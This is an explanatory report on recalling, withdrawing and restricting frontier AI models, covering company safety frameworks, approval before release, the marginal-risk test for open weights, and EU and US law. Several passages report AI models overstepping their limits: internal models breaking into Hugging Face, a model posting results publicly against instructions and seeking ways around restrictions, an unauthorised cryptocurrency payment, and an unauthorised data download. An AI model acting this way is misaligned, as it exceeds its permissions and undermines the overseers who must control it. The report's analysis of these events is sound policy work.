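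A provider that can correct its model may still not do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. Nine include conditions for halting a planned deployment, typically that a dangerous ability emerges before the company has safeguards ready for it. These promises are mainly about holding a model back, and few specify what happens to a model already in use.

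The table compares four companies' promises. The Anthropic entry is from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, and the OpenAI entry is from the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The other two entries are from secondary sources. Google's is from a summary in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and Amazon's is from a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). For Google and Amazon, "None quoted" therefore doesn't rule out a detail elsewhere in their frameworks.

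| Company | Promise | Trigger | Deadline for acting | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Two situations that depend on competitors | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | To "mitigate and contain" safety incidents | An event that meets the definition in its internal response plan | None | Response teams |
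| Google | To develop safeguards, which may include account moderation and user verification | None quoted | None quoted | None quoted |
| Amazon | To "apply appropriate safeguards" | Tests show that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold | None quoted | The development team |

None of these promises names a condition under which the company must withdraw a released model.

Anthropic commits to delaying a model in two situations, both involving a model that could take over the company's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In other cases it "would strongly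 consider pausing". Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every publicly deployed model and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can use each report as an occasion to withdraw a model, but the report doesn't oblige them to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 to promise less, reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models pose similar risks. The same reasoning reduces 500 units of harm to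 45 in the worked example. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision in which this reasoning plays a major role.

OpenAI comes close to naming triggers. When it accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions in which its justification might no longer hold. But if the justification fails for a model that EU law covers, its framework commits it only to reassess the risks and update its report on the model "as appropriate".

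OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident the company must be that they work, and so it "isn't much of a commitment". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

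In November, OpenAI described a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The limit applies to research jobs, not to models in public use.

### If the company will not act

Hosting a model protects people only if the company is willing to use its control. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a model disrupts customers, loses the company revenue and may expose it to legal claims, while a less careful competitor takes the business.

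They reply that a company must control a model to be able to correct it, even though control doesn't make the company willing to do so. A reluctant company can change its mind, or someone else can make it act. The June order, for example, didn't establish that Fable 5 was dangerous, but the model went offline even though Anthropic disagreed with the decision. No order could have taken copies on thousands of private machines offline.

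They also suggest ways to make companies more likely to act. A company can automate some responses, so that nobody has to choose between safety and revenue in the middle of an incident. It can also give more of its staff the authority to stop. Toyota let any production line worker halt the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon lets customer service staff take a product off sale after reports of defects. Developers could pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, and governments could require response plans and penalise companies that ignore them.

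In the worked example, the advantage of hosting is proportional to the chance that the company acts. A 50% chance would halve the advantage, from 493 units to about 247 and from 38 units to 19. So "protects nobody" is too strong, but the written promises give outsiders little basis for estimating the chance. O'Brien and colleagues themselves would rather prevent incidents than correct them, partly because competition may tempt companies to release models too early and rely on fixing them later.

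## The case that recall comes too late

Some researchers and campaigners want developers to show that a model is safe before anyone can use it, and they regard recall as a last resort.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, holds a strict version of this view. In a Guardian column of June 2026, summarised by AInauten, he called for licensing and minimum safety standards that apply before companies build and release the most advanced systems, like those for nuclear power, aircraft and buildings. According to a Stellar Moments report on a question session with him, Russell wants regulators to enforce limits by approving systems in advance, not by fining companies after a disaster. The limit would depend on the harm. A system that impersonated a human once a month might be acceptable, but for human extinction he suggested a limit of about a one in 100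 million chance per year. He expects companies to object that they don't know how to meet any numerical limit on risk, and replies that nobody would accept that excuse from the nuclear industry.

Other advocates take drug regulation as their model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, calls this approval stage "potentially the most powerful stage of regulatory intervention", because a company has most reason to cooperate while it waits for permission. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, the policy researcher Connor Dunlop adds that an approval gate gives a regulator valuable information before a risk has spread. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety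 lead at OpenAI wants companies to plan releases with "layers of redundancy", as nuclear operators do.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in his blog post *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026) that restricting Fable 5 won't help, because the problem is the general rise in what AI can do, not any one model. He thinks a real solution would take collective action that isn't possible at present. Anthropic called for something similar in June, an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*.

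Four arguments support putting safety before release, and they don't all support the same policy.

### Harm that is already complete

Withdrawing a model can't undo harm that has already happened, such as the spread of a pathogen design, and software can do a lot of damage before anyone steps in. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, an American financial firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software.

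An incident at OpenAI shows how quickly information can spread beyond a company's control. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that found a better way to train small language models as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model also posted them on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The incident was harmless, but a dangerous discovery could have spread in the same way.

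A company may also learn of the harm long after it is over. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its models did things nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one case a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and shutting that model down in the autumn would not have undone the download.

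### Models that were never on the market

A recall takes a model away from its customers, so it can't deal with harm from a model that hasn't been released. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing internally had broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

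A developer can still switch off a model that only its own staff use. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. But outsiders are less likely to notice a problem with an internal model, because customers can't complain about it and independent researchers can't test it. The public therefore depends on the developer to find the fault and act.

Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent harm from internal use. The models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. A regulator that approves models before release would rely on tests like this one. Harm from internal use is therefore a much stronger reason to regulate how companies build and test models, as Russell's licences would, than to require approval before sale.

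### Customers who depend on the model

Once people rely on a model, shutting it down causes harm of its own. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators may then press the company to keep it running.

The company also hesitates because it could lose business and face legal claims. Offering a substitute doesn't always help, because a customer's software may depend on a feature the substitute lacks. For example, if the substitute can process less text at once, requests that exceed its limit will fail. A company can require its business customers to keep a backup, but they may not comply, or the backup may be inadequate. O'Brien and colleagues worry that these pressures will lead developers to set too high a bar for intervening, or to neglect the systems they would need to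 intervene at all.

As customers come to depend on a model, a company needs stronger evidence of danger to justify withdrawing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do another 100 units of harm if it stayed in use. If withdrawing it in its first week would do customers 2 units of harm, the company should withdraw it once it sees more than a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. After a year, when customers have built products on the model, withdrawal might do 50 units of harm, and the company would need to see more than a 50% chance. This is awkward for supporters of recall, because withdrawal does the most harm long after release, which is when they argue some dangers first appear.

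There is little public evidence of how much harm losing a model causes. O'Brien and colleagues listed the question as unresolved in 2023, and the June 2026 shutdown added little evidence because customers had had Fable 5 for only three days.

While defending itself against OpenAI's models, Hugging Face turned to a commercial model for help, but that model's safeguards against hacking hindered its response team. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). The commercial model was still available, so the harm came from restricting a model's behaviour rather than shutting it down, and Hugging Face did find a substitute. Still, the episode shows that a safety measure can fail a legitimate user in an emergency, and that the user may respond by moving to a model whose developer can't recall it.

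Delaying a release has drawbacks too, since people go without a useful tool. But nobody has yet built a product or an emergency service around an unreleased model, so a delay is less likely than a withdrawal to break something that already works.

### Releasing sooner because recall is possible

If a company believes it can fix a model later, it may test the model less thoroughly before release. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their own proposal but conclude that the size of the effect is unclear. They found that staff at leading companies had described delaying products to run safety tests, but also found reports of companies rushing products out.

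An earlier release isn't always more reckless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 sooner because it could replace the biology classifier later, but it made up for the initial classifier's imprecision by making it stricter.

The worrying case is a company that releases a model early and takes no such precaution. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a company, because they can't observe when it would have released the model if later corrections had been impossible.

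### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

Governments and companies can start by limiting a model to a few users instead of releasing it fully or delaying it indefinitely. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, on 26 June 2026. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government about their participation. An executive order earlier that month had called for voluntary government review of powerful models before release, but agencies had not yet worked out the details.

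AP (2026) reported that about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration got access at first. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, telling Fortune that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in Sol, and it planned further attacks by human testers during the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. The company judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, because the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself.

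OpenAI agreed to the preview as the quickest route to a general release while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. But it objected to making such previews the "long-term default", arguing that this would keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks.

While the preview ran, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July (Quartz, 2026), ending a 13-day restriction.

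The preview was much weaker than the licensing Russell wants. No law required it, and the government had published no standard for the model to meet. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing "company by company" who could have the newest model. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan pointed out that a company had no way to appeal. These complaints are about how the government ran the process, and a licensing law with published criteria could answer them. The preview also provides little evidence on whether restricting release in this way prevents harm, because neither OpenAI nor the government has shown what would have happened without it.

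### What testing misses

Supporters of recall reply that no test before release can find everything, and an incident with Sol's own family of models supports them. Forlini reports that on 26 June, the day the preview began, one of these models made an unauthorised payment during OpenAI's own tests from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, so neither it nor the government knew about the failure when the government approved the general release in July.

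OpenAI draws the same lesson from the internal model that posted its results in public. Its standard tests had not revealed how persistently the model would look for ways around restrictions, and staff found this out by using it under supervision. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. However, the safeguards work only where they are switched on, and OpenAI had deliberately left them off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

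A staged release depends on the same ability to withdraw access, because without it a small first stage only delays the full risk. OpenAI hosted Sol during the preview, so it could have cut off all 20 or so partners if one had found a serious flaw.

Drug regulation combines approval before release with oversight afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explains that the FDA assigns each product a level of risk, which determines how much testing it undergoes and how closely the agency monitors it once it is on sale. Someone who favours approval before release can therefore also want a power of recall.

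The remaining disagreement is about what developers should do when they know their tests are incomplete. OpenAI favors giving the model to a few people, watching closely and widening access as it learns. Under Russell's standard, a developer could not release the model until it had shown that the risk was low enough. OpenAI's approach is reasonable for most failures, since 20 customers can do limited damage before the company steps in. It is much harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user might be enough to cause severe harm.

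## The case for models that nobody can take back

Supporters of recall and supporters of approval before release both want someone to be able to keep a dangerous model from the public. A third group thinks people are often better off with a model that nobody can take away.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. The statement acknowledged that people can abuse open models but argued that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to a few approved companies would give those companies power over everyone else.

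Anthropic gave these critics a new example in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, complained that the company had "rug pulled" his access to the best tools. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

### What users gain from a permanent copy

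Scientists need a model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a hosted model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and that nobody would be able to check their results. OpenAI then agreed to keep the model available to researchers. If Codex had been an open-weight model, researchers could have kept using it without asking OpenAI. They could also have examined its internal calculations, which users of a hosted model normally can't see.

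A permanent copy also helps people with confidential data. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone or accept a rule like Fable 5's 30-day data retention. It can retrain the model on its own notes or on text in a local language without asking the provider's permission.

Most of these benefits don't strictly require public weights, as the table shows.

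| Benefit | Hosted model | Customer-run deployment | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same version for years | Only while the provider keeps it running | Until the contract or software key expires | Yes |
| Data stays on the user's machines | No | Yes | Yes, if the user runs the model |
| Freedom to retrain | Within the provider's limits | If the contract allows it | Yes, though a licence may set legal limits |
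| Protection from withdrawal | None | Partial, since the customer's right to use the model can end | Existing copies keep working |

A provider could give scientists most of what they need by keeping old versions running for them. Many providers offer business customers dated versions that stay fixed for a while. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise that outsiders could use them. Only the last row depends on nobody being able to revoke the model. It matters most to people who don't trust the provider, or the government with power over the provider, to keep the model available.

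### When a model changes under its users

Software that depends on a hosted model can stop working when the provider changes the model. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. From March to June, accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

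Narayanan and Kapoor objected that these results didn't show GPT-4 had become less able. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the marks as errors. On the prime number questions, neither version was working out the answer. The March version usually guessed "prime", and the June version usually guessed "composite". The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that its ability declined. Even so, the formatting change would have broken a customer's software if it passed GPT-4's code straight to another program.

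Some people depend on a model's personality as well as its abilities. OpenAI discovered this on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced a second removal, which took effect on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

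For *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the August protest. Some posters had built GPT-4o into their work, and others saw it as a companion. Lai found that people were especially likely to treat the matter as one of rights when they felt OpenAI had taken away their choice. The study explains why people protested, but it can't show how many users suffered or how badly, because people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

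GPT-4o is also an awkward example for people who want models to be permanent. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the model's agreeable manner encouraged suicidal users. If the families are right, some users were attached to a trait that was harming others, and OpenAI had good reason to withdraw the model.

Longer notice or a period with both models available would have helped many of the people who lost GPT-4o. OpenAI could have offered both without giving up the power to withdraw the model. But users would still have been relying on the company's promise, and in August 2025 they got no notice.

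### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the danger of people misusing a model's published weights should be measured by *marginal risk*, the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do with other tools. If a model gives instructions that are also in a library book, counting all the harm those instructions could cause would exaggerate the danger of releasing it.

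Their test has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The worked example in the case for hosting used the same reasoning when it left out harm that other freely available models would have caused anyway.

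In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that it was generally too incomplete to establish the marginal risk of open models. They then assessed two cases themselves. They saw little evidence of added risk from finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They did find added harm from sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators had made such pictures much easier to produce and existing defences worked poorly against them.

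Their conclusion about software flaws is out of date, because GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in browsers in 2026. The test still works, but someone has to repeat it as models improve.

The evidence most often missing is a comparison with what people can do without the model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared teams that planned a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That was reassuring about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about far more capable models such as Fable 5.

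OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, because an attacker with the weights could do the same. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's hosted o3 model and slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI decided that the improvement over open models was small enough to release the weights.

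The test is easiest to pass for a model like gpt-oss, which was released after others of similar ability. The first open model with a dangerous new ability is much harder to judge because there is no earlier release to learn from. The result depends partly on whether hosted models count as tools that people already have. If attackers can easily get past a hosted model's safeguards, publishing an equally capable model gives them little new, but it could give them a great deal if the safeguards work. A developer would need to know how often determined attackers succeed, and companies publish little about this.

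Even with an accurate test, a regulator can approve a series of releases that together do serious harm. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 10% over the last one, and the regulator considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, although every release passed. The regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, or by limiting the total risk.

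### Reactions abroad to the June suspension

The US order of June 2026 gave people outside the United States a new reason to want models that nobody could withdraw. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off everyone to comply. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, wrote that the main lesson was that "access to AI capabilities is crucial", according to Q Radio. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Narayan also described the most capable models as "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare".

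French president Emmanuel Macron threatened that Europe would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The European Commission said that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory", Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

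The calls for European independence came from rival parties. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, from Macron's party, alongside Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties in France and the Netherlands. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some researchers wanted Europe to invest heavily in its own models, while others thought it couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones.

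Governments did less in the following weeks than these statements might suggest. DW reported that the UK asked for an exemption from the order and the US refused. Austria wrote to the Commission proposing that the EU host Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* described the idea as unrealistic.

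Some of the largest plans came before the suspension. The Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but Nolan noted that the Commission had not decided how to pay for this. The UK's £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware was also public by 9 June, when Blackman (2026) described it in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*.

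More concrete steps came later. At the end of July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In November the UK government's Sovereign AI programme invested in Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

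On 2 December, seven European countries and the Commission launched EFAI, a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing power with €800 million that private partners have pledged over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start date.

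It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the suspension, since Europe was already trying to depend less on American technology. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, connected the two in December. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, she said that the US and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous.

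Companies had cheaper options. While the suspension was still in force, Siemens, Renault and Orange told a conference in Paris that combining American, Chinese and European models could keep them from depending on one supplier. Respublica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe's Sovereignty Conundrum* recommends this approach, with a program that sends each task to a suitable model and can switch if one becomes unavailable. It also warns that switching from one American model to another would leave a company exposed to the same government.

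In December, eight large companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, pledged to work together on AI projects. Their pledge doesn't show that European firms in general are giving up American models. Birchall (2026) reported in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* that 43% of organisations in a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute put cost and performance above sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

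Most of these governments want to move control to Europe rather than eliminate it. If a European laboratory hosts its models, the laboratory or a European government could cut off users as Anthropic did. Open weights would protect users from both. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. The Decoder objected that running Chinese models locally would replace one dependency with another. This is true of future versions, which the developer may decide not to publish, but a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded.

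### Mistakes that are permanent too

Nobody can correct a model release that can't be reversed. If a developer publishes a model and later discovers that it can help someone make a biological weapon, the permanent copies will also benefit anyone who wants to make such a weapon.

Defenders of open models reply that wide access also strengthens defence. Howard argues that far more people want to protect society than to harm it, so if everyone had powerful tools, most would use them well. A restricted model may also fail people who need it in an emergency, as Hugging Face found during the break-in by OpenAI's models. In June, according to DW, more than 170 technology executives wrote in an open letter that the order against Fable 5 had deprived cybersecurity defenders of their strongest tools.

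This reply is fairly convincing for software. Defenders can use a model to find a flaw before attackers do, and a single repair can protect millions of computers once their owners install it. The reply is much weaker for biology. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, and a thousand well-meaning scientists with the same model might not stop one attacker in time. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, an assessment of how easily society can defend itself, should therefore produce different results for the two threats.

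Another argument for caution is that waiting a year to publish a model's weights loses only a year's benefits. That is a good reason to delay publishing the most capable models, but not to keep the weights of old ones secret for ever.

GPT-4o could be a candidate for such a late release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the US in advanced AI. China's best models are often open, so people can probably already download something more capable than a model from May 2024. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would then add little to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would let researchers study it and users who are attached to it keep using it. OpenAI would still have to weigh the harm that the lawsuits allege, because after publishing the weights, it could never withdraw the model from a user who was being harmed.

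## The case for putting the power to recall under public law

A permanent copy of a model protects its owner if a provider or government cuts off access unfairly. The law could offer some of the same protection while keeping recall possible. A legislature would set the conditions for recalling a model, an agency would apply them to particular cases, and a court could overrule the agency.

Anthropic took this position on 12 June, the day it lost Fable 5 to a government order. It wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet this description. When the government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

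Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models in an essay published days before the order, though the company had an obvious interest in asking for more procedure once its product went offline. People with no product to protect agree with him. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that if Washington is going to switch models on and off for national security reasons, Congress must set standards and a defined process. He noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in court with Anthropic, had celebrated the order. Officials may have acted purely for security reasons, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't check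 whether they would have treated another company the same way.

### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes between withdrawal and recall. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawing an AI system as trying to stop it from reaching the market. Recalling a system that organisations and professionals already use means trying to get it back, take it out of service or disable it. If Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 under these definitions, closing it to new customers would have been a withdrawal, and cutting off existing business customers would have been a recall.

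Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a measure can count as a recall without recovering every copy. They cover only AI *systems*, which are products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Act regulates the underlying models separately and does not define recall for them. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, left both definitions unchanged, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

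The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to act without waiting for an order. These systems include those used by employers for hiring and by banks to judge creditworthiness, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and tell distributors and business users. The provider chooses the remedy, but national authorities can overrule it. The European Commission's *Article 83* allows them to recall a system even for a formal fault, such as a missing registration, if the provider doesn't correct it in time.

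Providers don't have this duty yet. After the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* gives its start date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### What the Commission can do now

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, already apply, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Under *Article 93* of the Act (European Commission), the Commission may "request" a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, the maximum for breaches of these rules (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

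Article 93 sets looser conditions for a recall than for a milder measure. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, and it can make any promises the provider offers in them binding and close the case.

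The Commission began with requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. Asked by a journalist on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission does not appear to have asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

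The Commission might not have been able to recall one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about such models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

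### The legal basis of the June letter

The US has no equivalent of Article 93, so the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

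Export law applies even inside the United States under the *deemed export* rule. If a company releases controlled technology in California to a foreign national who isn't a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A German engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa could lose access to Fable 5 while an American colleague could legally keep it. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

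Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about the Commerce Department's order, the first about its scope. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order restricted foreign nationals from all countries and did not explain which military use it meant. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

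The second doubt is whether using a hosted model involves an export at all. A user sends a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though skilled people can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

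Rozenshtein suggests a way round the problem. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

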